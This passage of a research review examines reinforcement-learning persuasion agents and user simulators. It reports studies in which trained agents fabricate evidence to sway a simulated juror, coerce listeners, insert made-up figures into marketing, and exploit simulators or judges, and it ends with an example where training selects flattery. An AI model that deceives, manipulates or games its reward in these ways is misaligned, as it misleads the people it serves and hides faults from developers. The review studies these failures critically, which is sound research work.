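| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, plain reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama, plain reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Plain training made the Qwen persuader more effective with the listener it practiced on but less effective with Phi-4 than before training. ToMAP more than doubled the persuader's effect on the training listener but left its effect on Phi-4 about the same as before training. The Llama persuader improved with all three listeners, so whether the skill transfers to new listeners can vary even when the reward is the same.

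The plainly trained Qwen persuader also repeated itself more as training went on, despite a penalty for repetition. This fits the finding in PersuasionTrace that repetition alone sways role-playing simulators, though the agent may just have run out of arguments. The ToMAP agent changed in ways most people would consider better arguing. It conceded points, sought common ground and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model, and it relied less on rhetoric and appeals to authority.

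In the study's human check, experts read 100 conversations and guessed the listener's final opinion on the five-point scale. Their guesses matched the model's own report 78% of the time, so the reports generally fit what the simulated listener had said. The check did not test persuasion, because the experts did not say whether the arguments had persuaded the experts themselves.

### Beliefs probed after every turn

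The PROBE-RPO method, from *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, measures the listener's beliefs without asking it to write anything. After each exchange, the system copies the conversation, adds a yes-or-no question to the copy, and reads the probabilities that the listener's model gives to "yes" and "no". It then discards the copy. The three questions are whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before.

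For question $k$ at turn $t$, the belief score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The average over the three questions is $B_t$, and the reward for the turn is half its change:

$$s_{t,k}=p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k}-p^{\text{no}}_{t,k},\qquad B_t=\frac{s_{t,1}+s_{t,2}+s_{t,3}}{3},\qquad r_t=\frac{B_t-B_{t-1}}{2}$$

The total reward adds these changes to a reward for the outcome:

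$$R=R^{\text{out}}+\lambda\sum_t r_t$$

The outcome reward includes 3 points for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for strategy. Over a conversation, the changes in belief add up to $(B_T-B_0)/2$, so the agent cannot earn extra reward by lowering the listener's belief and then raising it again.

"Yes" is the favorable answer to all three questions. If the listener's model tends to answer "yes" after any pleasant exchange, the agent earns reward for being pleasant. The second question also calls for a review of the persuader's technique, which is not a belief about the proposal. The researchers describe, but did not use, a question about whether the listener feels pressured, for which "yes" would reduce the agent's reward.

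A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with $\lambda=0.5$ won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for one trained on the outcome and the judge's score alone. This is partly because the changes in belief still give the agent something to learn from when all the attempts in a GRPO group end the same way.

With $\lambda=1$, the best agent raised the listener's measured belief about as much as the successful agent did, but it won acceptance in only 30.0% of scenarios. An agent rewarded for belief alone won acceptance in 19.2%. Measured belief no longer reliably predicted the listener's decision, as it was meant to, even though the same model supplied both.

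The successful agent usually began by asking about the listener's concerns, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision. *Implicit Beliefs* says the agent learned this pattern through reinforcement learning, "without any explicit instruction about conversational phasing". But the agent's prompt told it to "diagnose first", and the judge rewarded asking questions before arguing. The agent therefore did not have to discover this approach, though training made it better at following the advice.

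### What success with an unfamiliar listener shows

The PROBE-RPO agent won full acceptance from its training listener, Qwen3-14B, in 52% of a 60-scenario subset. With two listener models not used in training, it did so in 75% of scenarios for GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In each case it beat the prompted persuaders it was compared with. These results make it unlikely that the agent had merely found a phrase that works on Qwen.

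But all three listeners had the same instructions, which were to end a conversation that has stalled, reject a proposal that goes against their values, and accept once the persuader has resolved every meaningful concern. A persuader that learns to satisfy this procedure should do well with any model that follows it. Many people don't decide this way. They may refuse even after the persuader has answered every objection, or agree because they are tired of the subject.

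The three models may also judge arguments similarly for reasons unrelated to their instructions, as Chen, Chen and Li's models did on ChangeMyView. An argument that works on all three may therefore be good, or it may appeal to a preference they share. *Implicit Beliefs* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested its agent on people.

### Prosecutors who invent evidence

A persuasive agent's lies are usually hard to detect because it can bring in facts from anywhere. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a game built from 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The agent plays the prosecutor, receives a numbered list of evidence, and has three rounds to persuade a simulated juror, who sees only what the prosecutor presents. Any specific fact that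 appears in neither the list nor the description of the charge is a fabrication.

The juror, played by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reports a probability of guilt after each round. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. If $\mu_0$ is the starting probability and $\mu_3$ the final one, the reward is

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f$$

where $r_f$ is a score for using the required format. Nothing in the formula depends on how the prosecutor moved the juror, although the prompt did tell the prosecutor to be honest.

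Wei and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 with GRPO. The average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, out of a possible 0.9. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. After training against the stubborn juror, nearly every game contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% after training against the neutral juror.

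To see what else had changed, a language model checked each game for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues class as misaligned, meaning that they distort the facts or coerce the listener. The number of these strategies per game rose by more than 25%. Three grew most:

- false information, such as an invented witness or document;
- misrepresentation, which distorts a real item of evidence;
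- belief coercion, which tells the juror what probability or verdict to reach.

The count may understate the change, because the 31 strategies that Wei and colleagues accept include putting the listener under time pressure and creating a sense of scarcity.

In one game, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. The stubborn juror moved from 0.1 to 0.45 in the first round, and its reply mentioned that there was no confession and no eyewitness to the theft. In the second round, the prosecutor produced two items that were not in the evidence. One was a note in one defendant's handwriting that read "I took the clothes". The other was surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place before 1914.

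The simulated juror had little reason to doubt the invented evidence. Its prompt warned that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but added that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". A juror who follows that instruction has to treat an invented confession as a real one. The prosecutor was to that extent exploiting the simulator, because real jurors have no such guarantee and also hear from the defense.

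The handwritten note might still deceive a person who couldn't check it, just as a false booking confirmation would, but the surveillance video probably wouldn't. The study had no human listeners, so it doesn't show how many of the fabrications would deceive people. Without further training, both models also invented more claims outside the courtroom, when they played a seller arranging a house viewing or a nutritionist advising a patient.

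### What the reward favored

Wei and colleagues tested two explanations for the fabrication. One is that the reward favored it. They collected 8,800 games from the two models under various prompts, some of which told the model to use only one strategy. For each strategy they calculated how closely its use went with the juror's final belief. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some prompts and models are more persuasive in general, so they first removed both effects:

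$$r_k^{\text{adj}}=\mathrm{Corr}(\tilde x_k,\tilde y)$$

Here $\tilde x_k$ indicates whether strategy $k$ appeared and $\tilde y$ is the final belief, each after subtracting its typical value for the case and for the combination of prompt and model.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies with the strongest positive correlations, as were some honest strategies, such as logical appeals. An agent could therefore earn reward through either dishonesty or good reasoning, and training could reinforce whichever was easier for the model.

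These correlations don't prove that the strategies caused the shifts. A prosecutor may announce that guilt is over 90% likely because the juror is already close to that figure. The announcement could also work because of the setup, since the juror has to report a single number and a language model may move its answer towards a number in its input. People are open to a similar influence, but perhaps not to the same degree.

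### Deliberate lies or unnoticed ones

The other explanation is that the model doesn't detect that its claims lack support. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked each version of the model whether they were true. In one test, they gave the model the case and the evidence. In the other, they returned it to the point in the trial just before it made the claim, and the judge interrupted with a question that the model had to answer truthfully.

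Any given version of the model recognized false claims more easily when they came from later in training, so the fabrications had become cruder. But later versions were worse at recognizing the same claims as false. All versions made more mistakes in the middle of the trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication results from failing to notice that a claim is false rather than from deliberate deception.

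The evidence from outside the trial supports this fairly well, since calling a false claim true gave the model no advantage there. The answers given during the trial are harder to interpret, because a prosecutor that says its own invented evidence is true may be mistaken or may still be arguing its case.

### How well the fixes worked

Wei and colleagues first tried to reduce misaligned strategies through prompting and fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, a prompt that listed the permitted and forbidden strategies reduced the number of misaligned strategies by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger. Fine-tuning on 614 games without any such strategies reduced it further, by up to 45.1% in the smaller model when GPT-5.4-mini had written the examples. The benefit faded once reinforcement learning rewarded the models only for the juror's belief. The models' reasoning still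 correctly identified the strategies the prompt forbade, but those strategies appeared in their arguments anyway.

A penalty worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that a judge model found:

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f-0.3\sum_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if strategy $k$ appears in the game and 0 if it doesn't. With the stubborn juror, three such strategies cancel the largest possible gain in belief. The table gives the changes after 200 training steps, with the list of permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt:

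| Training | Misaligned strategies, 4B and 8B models | Shift in juror's belief, 4B and 8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −56.7% and −55.3% | +27.3% and +26.0% |
| Penalty after examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% and −60.5% | +31.0% and +48.5% |

The penalty removed much of the agents' persuasiveness. Without it, the shift in belief had grown by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. Even so, with both the examples and the penalty, these small models struck a balance between persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

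Coercive strategies fell more than distortions of fact. One reason may be that the formula counts each strategy only once per game, so a prosecutor receives the same penalty for inventing one witness as for inventing five. A penalty for each false claim might reduce distortions more, though Wei and colleagues did not report testing one.

The same model played the juror, supplied the penalties and measured the improvement, so an agent could have learned to hide its strategies from that model. This is less likely because human annotators reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 games, including some from agents trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The pattern also held when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror.

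The last fix was to train the model to recognize fabrications alongside the persuasion task. It learned to recognize them with nearly perfect accuracy, but it used almost as many misaligned strategies as before. Agents trained with the penalty fabricated less without becoming much better at recognizing fabrications. If the model fabricated mainly because it didn't notice it was doing so, better recognition should have helped much more. The reward therefore looks like the more important cause.

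### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) directly rewarded models for simulated people's choices, which matter more to a seller than changes in belief. The models had three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. Each prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. The models wrote single messages rather than holding conversations, but their training signal also came from simulated people.

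The model, either Qwen3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o mini then played an audience of 20 people, each of whom commented on both and picked one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version the majority preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The gains were modest. The best trained models won 56.3% of comparisons with the original for sales, 54.9% for elections and 57.5% for social media, where 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o also checked 1,024 messages per task for misleading or harmful content. On four of the five checks, the rate of such content rose in both models with every training method. The fifth check was for made-up figures in social media posts, and there the rate rose for Qwen and fell for Llama.

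El and Zou summarize their results as trade-offs, such as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% increase in sales had a 5.7% rise in deception. The 14.0% rise came from the text-feedback version, whose sales gain was 5.9 points. The summary for elections also combines a gain from one model with harms from another.

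The relative increases also correspond to very different absolute changes. Misrepresentation rose 14.0%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o ran the check three times and flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the original model's pitches and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's, so the rise could easily be noise. The strongest result is for Qwen on social media, where the share of posts with figures that weren't in the article rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. All three checks agreed closely on this result.

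The harm also depended on who was in the audience. The original audience members had short biographies, some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains were at least as large on average. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaign speeches still increased, but made-up figures in speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

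Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, found a related effect without changing a model's parameters. Agents competed for contracts from a client played by GPT-4o, then rewrote their own instructions based on the result. When the rules allowed deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after a single revision, and the model made more false claims. The client could not see what the bidders could actually do, so a human in the same position might well have believed them too.

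### The sales pitches that people judged

El and Zou also tested one of their trained models on people, which none of the persuasion experiments above did. They showed participants two descriptions of each of 49 products, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained for sales with text feedback. Participants chose the description that would make them more likely to buy. After El and Zou excluded two people who failed attention checks, the remaining 38 had chosen the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

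If the training had only taught Llama to exploit a quirk of GPT-4o mini, people should have had no preference, and the figure should have been near 50%. El and Zou calculate that chance alone would produce a result this far from 50% less than once in 5,000 tests. They also note that the result closely matches the 55.9% the model achieved with simulated customers, and call this strong transfer from simulation to reality.

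The calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, but about 19 people judged each pair of descriptions. If one description is plainly better written, most of them will choose it, and their choices together say little more than a few would about how the model does on other products. When choices about the same pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+18\rho}$$

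El and Zou's result is 3.8 standard errors above 50%. That would fall to about 2.3 with $\rho=0.1$, still above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, and to about 1.8 with $\rho=0.2$, which is below it. They do not report $\rho$. The transfer is likely, but less certain than it appears from the published figure. The close match with the simulated result is partly luck, since even the uncorrected margin of error is about 3 points either way.

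The test also provides little evidence about deception. El and Zou did not report whether the descriptions that people preferred were misleading. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches, so 49 of them would include one or two flagged ones. Even if every participant had chosen the trained model's description in those cases, its share would have risen by only about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the 6-point advantage must have come from something else, unless GPT-4o missed much of the deception.

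Two explanations remain. The trained model may have explained more clearly what a product does, or it may have added appealing but uninformative phrases that sway people as well as simulated users. In one of El and Zou's examples, the original model did not say what a watch case was made of. One trained version called the materials "high-quality", and the text-feedback version said the case was silicone, which the product description did not mention. Participants could not check whether these claims were true, and they spent no money and received no product.

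The model tested with human participants was also among those with the smallest measured increase in dishonesty. Nobody has shown people the Qwen posts with invented figures, or the campaign speeches. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications because they know things a simulated audience does not. Researchers could test this by showing participants the article or the full product details after they choose, then asking whether they would make the same choice again.

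## Building simulated users that are harder to exploit

Small repairs to simulated users, such as fine-tuning on WildChat, raising the temperature or storing beliefs in a Bayesian network, each address one fault. More ambitious projects train the simulator itself with reinforcement learning, often rewarding it for passing as human, or make it withhold information until the agent earns it. These methods can remove quirks that people don't share, but they also introduce new faults, and the better they work, the more closely the simulator copies people's weaknesses.

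### Thoughts and difficult behavior

*MIMESIS*, published by a team at Meta in October 2026, trains simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three steps. In the first, the model learns to predict the user's next message in 21.2 million examples from 62 conversation datasets. This teaches the model to write like a user, but also makes it stop reasoning. On a test called MISTAKES, the 9B model's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.7%, and the median length of the text it wrote before answering fell from 540 words to 56. Conversation logs don't include people's thoughts, so the model had learned to answer at once.

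The second step uses ThoughtTrace, a collection of 2,155 conversations in which people reported why they sent their messages and how they reacted to the replies. The model learns to write such a thought privately before each message. The finished simulator again reasoned at length and scored 63.0% on MISTAKES. Users reported the ThoughtTrace thoughts themselves, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed the private notes that trained the simulator in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*.

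In the third step, reinforcement learning teaches the simulator 13 kinds of difficult behavior that GPT-5.6 found in ThoughtTrace. By far the most common, at about 41% of cases, was judging a reply by a standard the user had never stated. Other users added requirements after the agent had made progress, declined to answer its questions, or left something out and then blamed the agent for not guessing it. The rest of the list is:

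- insisting on something impossible
- switching tasks abruptly
- adding restrictions that rule out the proposed solution
- asserting something false
- complaining without saying what is wrong
- dropping a request before it is resolved
- contradicting themselves
- packing too much into one request
- belittling the agent

The simulator practices these behaviors as a customer talking to a fixed support agent. In a third of the scenarios it has no special behavior to show, so that it doesn't become difficult with everyone. A judge model, GPT-5.5, scores from 0 to 1 whether the behavior appeared ($e$), whether it came at a suitable moment ($p$), how natural it was ($n$) and whether the customer kept to the facts of the case ($c$):

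$$r=\frac{2e+1.5p+n+0.5c}{5}$$

The reward is halved if the simulator announces the behavior ("as a frustrated customer, I will now...") instead of showing it, as the 9B model did in 41% of its early attempts. The reward gives more weight to bad behavior than to accuracy, so a simulated customer that behaves badly in a perfectly natural way but gets every fact wrong still earns 0.9.

Training on the 13 behaviors raised the simulator's similarity to τ-bench's human customers from 73.9 to 80.2 on a version of the User-Sim Index without the survey. A language model could still tell the simulator's conversations from people's about 89% of the time, compared with 92% for conversations simulated by Claude Opus 5, the best model from outside the project.

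*MIMESIS* also reports that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with people as customers, 82% to 84% with leading commercial models, and close to 63.6% with the 9B simulator. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had already measured the same 63.6% with people and an older agent, GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, some of the gap between people and the commercial models comes from a better agent rather than easier customers, and the 9B simulator is harder to serve than people are.

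One example shows the simulator being too difficult. The customer wants to exchange a lamp but is reluctant to share personal details. The human participant playing this customer asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave them immediately. The 9B simulator refused throughout and asked for a transfer. An agent that often met such customers might learn to give up on them or to skip the identity check.

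### What agents learned from MIMESIS

To test the simulator in training, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent on five kinds of task, once with GPT-5.5 as the user and once with the 9B simulator. They then tested both resulting agents on eight kinds of task with nine user models that weren't used in training either agent. Five of these users were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, and four were purpose-built simulators.

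A third agent also received coaching. After each of its replies, a coach model reads the simulator's private thought and next message and writes a note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent that can see the note then rescores the reply word by word. Each word gets a weight

$$g=\sigma\big(5\,[\log p_{\text{note}}-\log p_{\text{no note}}]\big)$$

and the update reinforces words with high weights more. If the note raises a word's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the weight is 0.88. If it lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.2, the weight is 0.12. After training, the agent works without notes.

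The table gives average scores over the nine users. The persuasion column leaves out Claude Opus 5, which refused to play that role:

| Agent | Overall | τ-bench | FunctionGym | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 44.0 |
| Trained with GPT-5.5 | 26.1 | 14.1 | 6.3 | 34.6 |
| Trained with MIMESIS | 29.5 | 15.6 | 20.5 | 43.7 |
| Trained with MIMESIS and coaching | 31.1 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 45.0 |

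The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher overall than the one trained with GPT-5.5 for all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Its advantage was large on FunctionGym, but on τ-bench's customer-service tasks it did better with only five users, equally well with two and worse with two.

The persuasion scores, which measure how far the user's stated opinion moves, suggest that GPT-5.5 was a poor simulated user to train with. Persuasion was one of the five training tasks, yet training with GPT-5.5 made the agent less persuasive than before with all eight test users. Training with MIMESIS avoided most of that decline but did not make the agent more persuasive on average. GPT-5.5 was not among the test users, so we can't tell from these results whether the agent trained with it had learned to exploit it or had learned little.

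No people talked to any of these agents, and *MIMESIS* acknowledges that simulators from different families may share biases. It is also unclear what made the simulator better for training agents. The team tested a version of the simulator without the behavior training, but did not use that version to train an agent.

### A simulator can exploit its judge

A judge model supplied much of MIMESIS's reward, and a simulator trained this way can learn to exploit the judge, just as an agent can learn to exploit a simulator.

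In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the next line in everyday conversations. A judge model of the same size scored how well each line matched the meaning and information of what the person had really said. The scores rose steadily, but the model's lines got longer and restated what the other speaker had said, sometimes word for word. The model also asked needless questions and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Offering alternatives makes sense if the judge looks for the information in the real reply, since a line that says several things is more likely to include it. The researchers blocked the simpler tricks with filters and a reward for suitable length, but the model learned others.

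They measured the damage in two ways. One was the average log-probability the model gave to people's real replies, where a number closer to zero is better. The other was how often two human annotators preferred the model's line to the real one in 100 conversations:

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's scores | −4.4 | 0% |
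| Judge's scores, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | −1.72 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning rewarded for predicting real replies | −1.24 | 49.8% |

In the last method, the model writes a thought $z$ about the conversation $x$ and earns more when the thought makes the person's real reply $y$ more probable:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

This model is trained without a judge, so it can't learn to produce whatever a judge scores highly. Reasoning improved this model but made the judge-trained one worse, presumably because reasoning helps a model optimize whatever objective it is given.

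The study is small, and its judge was weak. The same tricks worked less well when the judge was Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers considered too expensive to use for training. An agent that practiced with the judge-trained simulator would be talking to a long-winded user who agrees with everything, even though the developer would see an excellent realism score.

### Training simulators to pass as human

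A stronger judge with a different question may do better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, show a judge about 50 times the simulator's size two replies to the same message, one real and one simulated, along with the user's earlier messages. The judge scores from 1 to 7 which reply the person wrote, where 7 means it is sure that the simulated reply is the real one. Their method, Turing-RL, converts this score $s$ into a reward:

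$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

The reward is capped at a score of 5 because, in early runs, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. A score of 7 therefore earns no more than a score of 5, which limits how much the simulator can gain by exaggerating but doesn't stop it from exploiting the judge's blind spots to reach 5.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real reply. If the two were indistinguishable, people would choose the simulated one half the time:

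| Simulator's training | Chat: simulated reply chosen | Reddit: simulated reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real replies | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

The gains therefore carried over from the judge to people, at least compared with imitation alone. However, people chose the simulator's chat messages over real ones 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points, which is above the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. The simulator may have learned how people expect a person to sound, which differs somewhat from how people write.

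These results seem to contradict those of Gandhi and colleagues, whose judge-trained model never beat a real reply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the prediction reward, and it did worse than their own method. But their version left out the part that trains the model directly on the real replies. Their judge was also far larger than the one Gandhi and colleagues used, compared each reply with a real one, and scored on a capped scale. The two studies therefore disagree more about weak judges than about judges in general.

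A simulator that always writes the most typical reply could also pass every comparison in a test on single messages, yet never play the rare user who loses their temper. No one trained an agent with Turing-RL's simulator.

### A judge that changes with the simulator

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, deal with judge exploitation by replacing the judge. They built their simulator for Ash, a mental health chatbot, by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 160,000 sessions with real users. They then trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell real sessions from simulated ones. After each message, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the user is real. A message's reward is how much it changes the log-odds:

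$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

A message that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 earns a reward of $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The simulator writes eight alternatives at the points where it did best and worst, and learns to prefer the more convincing ones. Each round uses a fixed set of these comparisons, and the next round begins by training a new discriminator on the latest simulator's messages. The new discriminator can then learn to detect tricks that fooled the previous one. The team ran three rounds.

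Even in *DIAL*'s best results, the discriminator's accuracy was about 53% after the first message and 87% to 90% by the 25th, so the abstract's description of its final accuracy as near-random holds only at the start of a conversation. Small oddities add up over a session, which is the kind of accumulating error the simulation lemma describes.

The method made the simulator better at predicting how chatbots would perform. GPT-5 looked for faults in the replies of 14 chatbots, such as dismissing a user's feelings. The correlation between the chatbots' fault rates with simulated users and with real users was 0.53 before the three rounds, 0.82 after the second and 0.78 after the third. When prompted models simulated the users, the correlation was 0.48 to 0.63, and the chatbots had too few occasions to make mistakes. With only 14 chatbots these figures are rough, and the true correlation behind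 the 0.82 could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.94. Zhu and colleagues did not ask people to judge the simulated conversations and left training an agent for later work.

### The trouble with synthetic data

All these methods depend on real conversations, which are expensive to collect and often private. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua say they spent a month trying to avoid using them while developing HumanLM, another simulator. They used the same algorithm to train one model on 10,000 synthetic replies to Reddit posts and another on about 10,000 real ones. The reward, which measured similarity to the target reply, rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely changed on the real data.

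Their explanation is that language models write alike. Replies by GPT-4o mini were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own replies, while people's replies varied far more and were less predictable. Asked to comment on a post about whether politics and social media ruin your life, a model wrote replies that weighed both sides or, with a better prompt, picked one side for much the same reasons each time. Real users mocked the poster or argued that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

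A rising reward on synthetic data may therefore mean only that one language model has learned to resemble another. Wu and Khatua did not test both models on the same real replies, however, so the synthetic data may still have taught something useful about people. They also think a small amount of real data could guide the writing of better synthetic data.

### Information the agent has to earn

Synthetic conversations can teach a simulator something that real ones rarely contain. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, wanted a user who opens up only to an agent that listens well. Their simulated user has a list of things it might say, sorted into facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. A hidden level from 0 to 4 determines how deep it may go:

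| Level | What the agent has to do | Deepest thing the user may say |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Facts |
| 1 | Ask a relevant open question, or let the topic continue naturally | Facts |
| 2 | Reflect or name a feeling accurately, without judging it or rushing to advice | Feelings |
| 3 | Keep this up for at least two exchanges in a row | Feelings |
| 4 | Respond to a disclosed feeling without avoiding it or lecturing | Deep vulnerabilities |

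*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that uses this simulator, gives the example of a frightened woman who is about to marry. If the agent observes that marriage seems to her like giving up her own say, she admits that she fears losing control of her life. If it tells her warmly that the feeling is normal and that the couple will be very happy, she replies "mm." and the level drops. The reassurance sounds kinder, and an ordinary simulated user would probably thank the agent for it.

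To measure the effect, Liu, He and colleagues had each simulated person talk to a good agent and to one that provoked them. A person scored +1 if they got beyond facts only with the good agent, −1 if only with the provoking one, and 0 otherwise. In English, the average score was 0.14 for an untrained model and 0.68 for a trained one. In Chinese, where they could vary the training data, it was 0.61 after training on synthetic conversations alone and 0.08 after training on real ones alone.

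The gates also affect which agents score well. The researchers ranked 12 companion agents with the full simulator, then with a version whose training data didn't state which behavior unlocked which item. One agent moved by three places, while rerunning the original test with new random choices moved agents by at most one. The effect is modest, and the comparison doesn't isolate the gates, because the second simulator had still learned from the conversations to reveal more to better agents. Replacing the simulator with a prompted GPT-5.1 moved agents by at most two places but raised every agent's score, by 0.52 points. Developers who looked only at the ranking would not notice that the simulated user had become easier to please.

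Whether people open up this way is less certain. In 999 real conversations, deep disclosures tended to come after the agent had met the conditions, as the design assumes. But how well the agent met them did not reliably predict how much the person eventually revealed.

So far researchers have used the gates only to test agents. Training agents on them would expose the rules to exploitation. An agent could learn to name a feeling twice in a row because that opens the next gate, whether or not it suits the person. Under the rules, a bland reply sends a user at level 4 back to level 1, while a lecture lowers the level by only one, though it also makes the user guarded about the subject. An agent trained to keep the level high could therefore learn to lecture when it has nothing good to say. A reward for deep disclosure would also encourage the agent to get lonely people to reveal their secrets,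 which may not be good for them.

### The best imitation may not be the best predictor

The scores for these simulators measure different things. Bernard and Balog separate two of them. For training an agent, they argue, a simulator should choose its next action as people would. If $\pi_U$ is the behavior of real users and $\pi_{U^*}$ that of the simulator, the aim is to

$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathrm{sim}(\pi_{U^*},\pi_U)$$

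A simulator used to evaluate agents should predict how well they will perform with people, as well as rank them correctly. Suppose two agents succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. One simulator predicts 5% and 80%, and another predicts 15% and 25%. Both rank the agents correctly, but only the second realistically estimates the difference between them.

In their experiments, Bernard and Balog found several pairs of simulators in which the one that imitated people better was worse at predicting an agent's performance. An imitation score averages over everything a user does, while an agent's success may depend on a few moments. For example, a simulator that copies people's typing and small talk perfectly but never notices a wrong booking will imitate people better than a stiff, wordy one that always notices, but it will predict performance worse.

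Later simulators also differed in how accurately they evaluated agents, even when they behaved similarly. In the τ-bench comparison in *MIMESIS*, a simulator called Osim-8B matched people's behavior about as well as MIMESIS did, but its error in predicting the agent's success rate was about twice as large (0.135 versus 0.069). Liu, He and colleagues trained a small and a large simulator that opened up to good agents about equally, but the large one's ranking of the 12 agents correlated more closely with the published ranking (0.993 versus 0.853).

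Training is a stricter test of a simulator than either score, because the simulator has to react correctly to the differences between an agent's attempts, including attempts no earlier agent would have made. In the companion data, the agent was rated good in only 2.28% of the rated real conversations, so a simulator fitted to those logs has very few examples of how people respond to a good agent. This is presumably why the version trained on real data alone hardly distinguished good agents from bad ones. As an agent improves in training, it increasingly behaves in ways that those logs barely cover.

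Synthetic conversations can fill the gap, but they rely on a theory of how people would respond. A developer could instead collect new evidence during training by pausing to have people talk to the current agent, then retraining the simulator on those conversations before continuing. At the $10 a session that Suh and colleagues paid, 500 sessions after each of five rounds would cost $25,000, far less than the $1 million for training on people directly. DIAL already applies the same idea to its discriminator, which it updates as the simulator changes.

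### The limit of realism

Suppose all of this works and the simulator reacts exactly as people do. The simulation lemma then gives a gap of zero, so whatever the agent earns in simulation it will also earn with people. That includes what it earns by manipulating them. Consider an agent that can use one of three strategies and is rewarded with the user's approval:

| Strategy | Approval from a flawed simulator | Approval from a faithful simulator and from people |
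|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Exploiting a quirk | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the flawed simulator, training selects the quirk, which people dislike, so a trial exposes the problem. With the faithful simulator, the quirk no longer raises the score, and training selects flattery instead. The trial result matches the simulated score, and the developer releases the agent. Making the simulator realistic has removed simulator exploitation but left a vulnerability that simulated and real users share, which is harder to notice.

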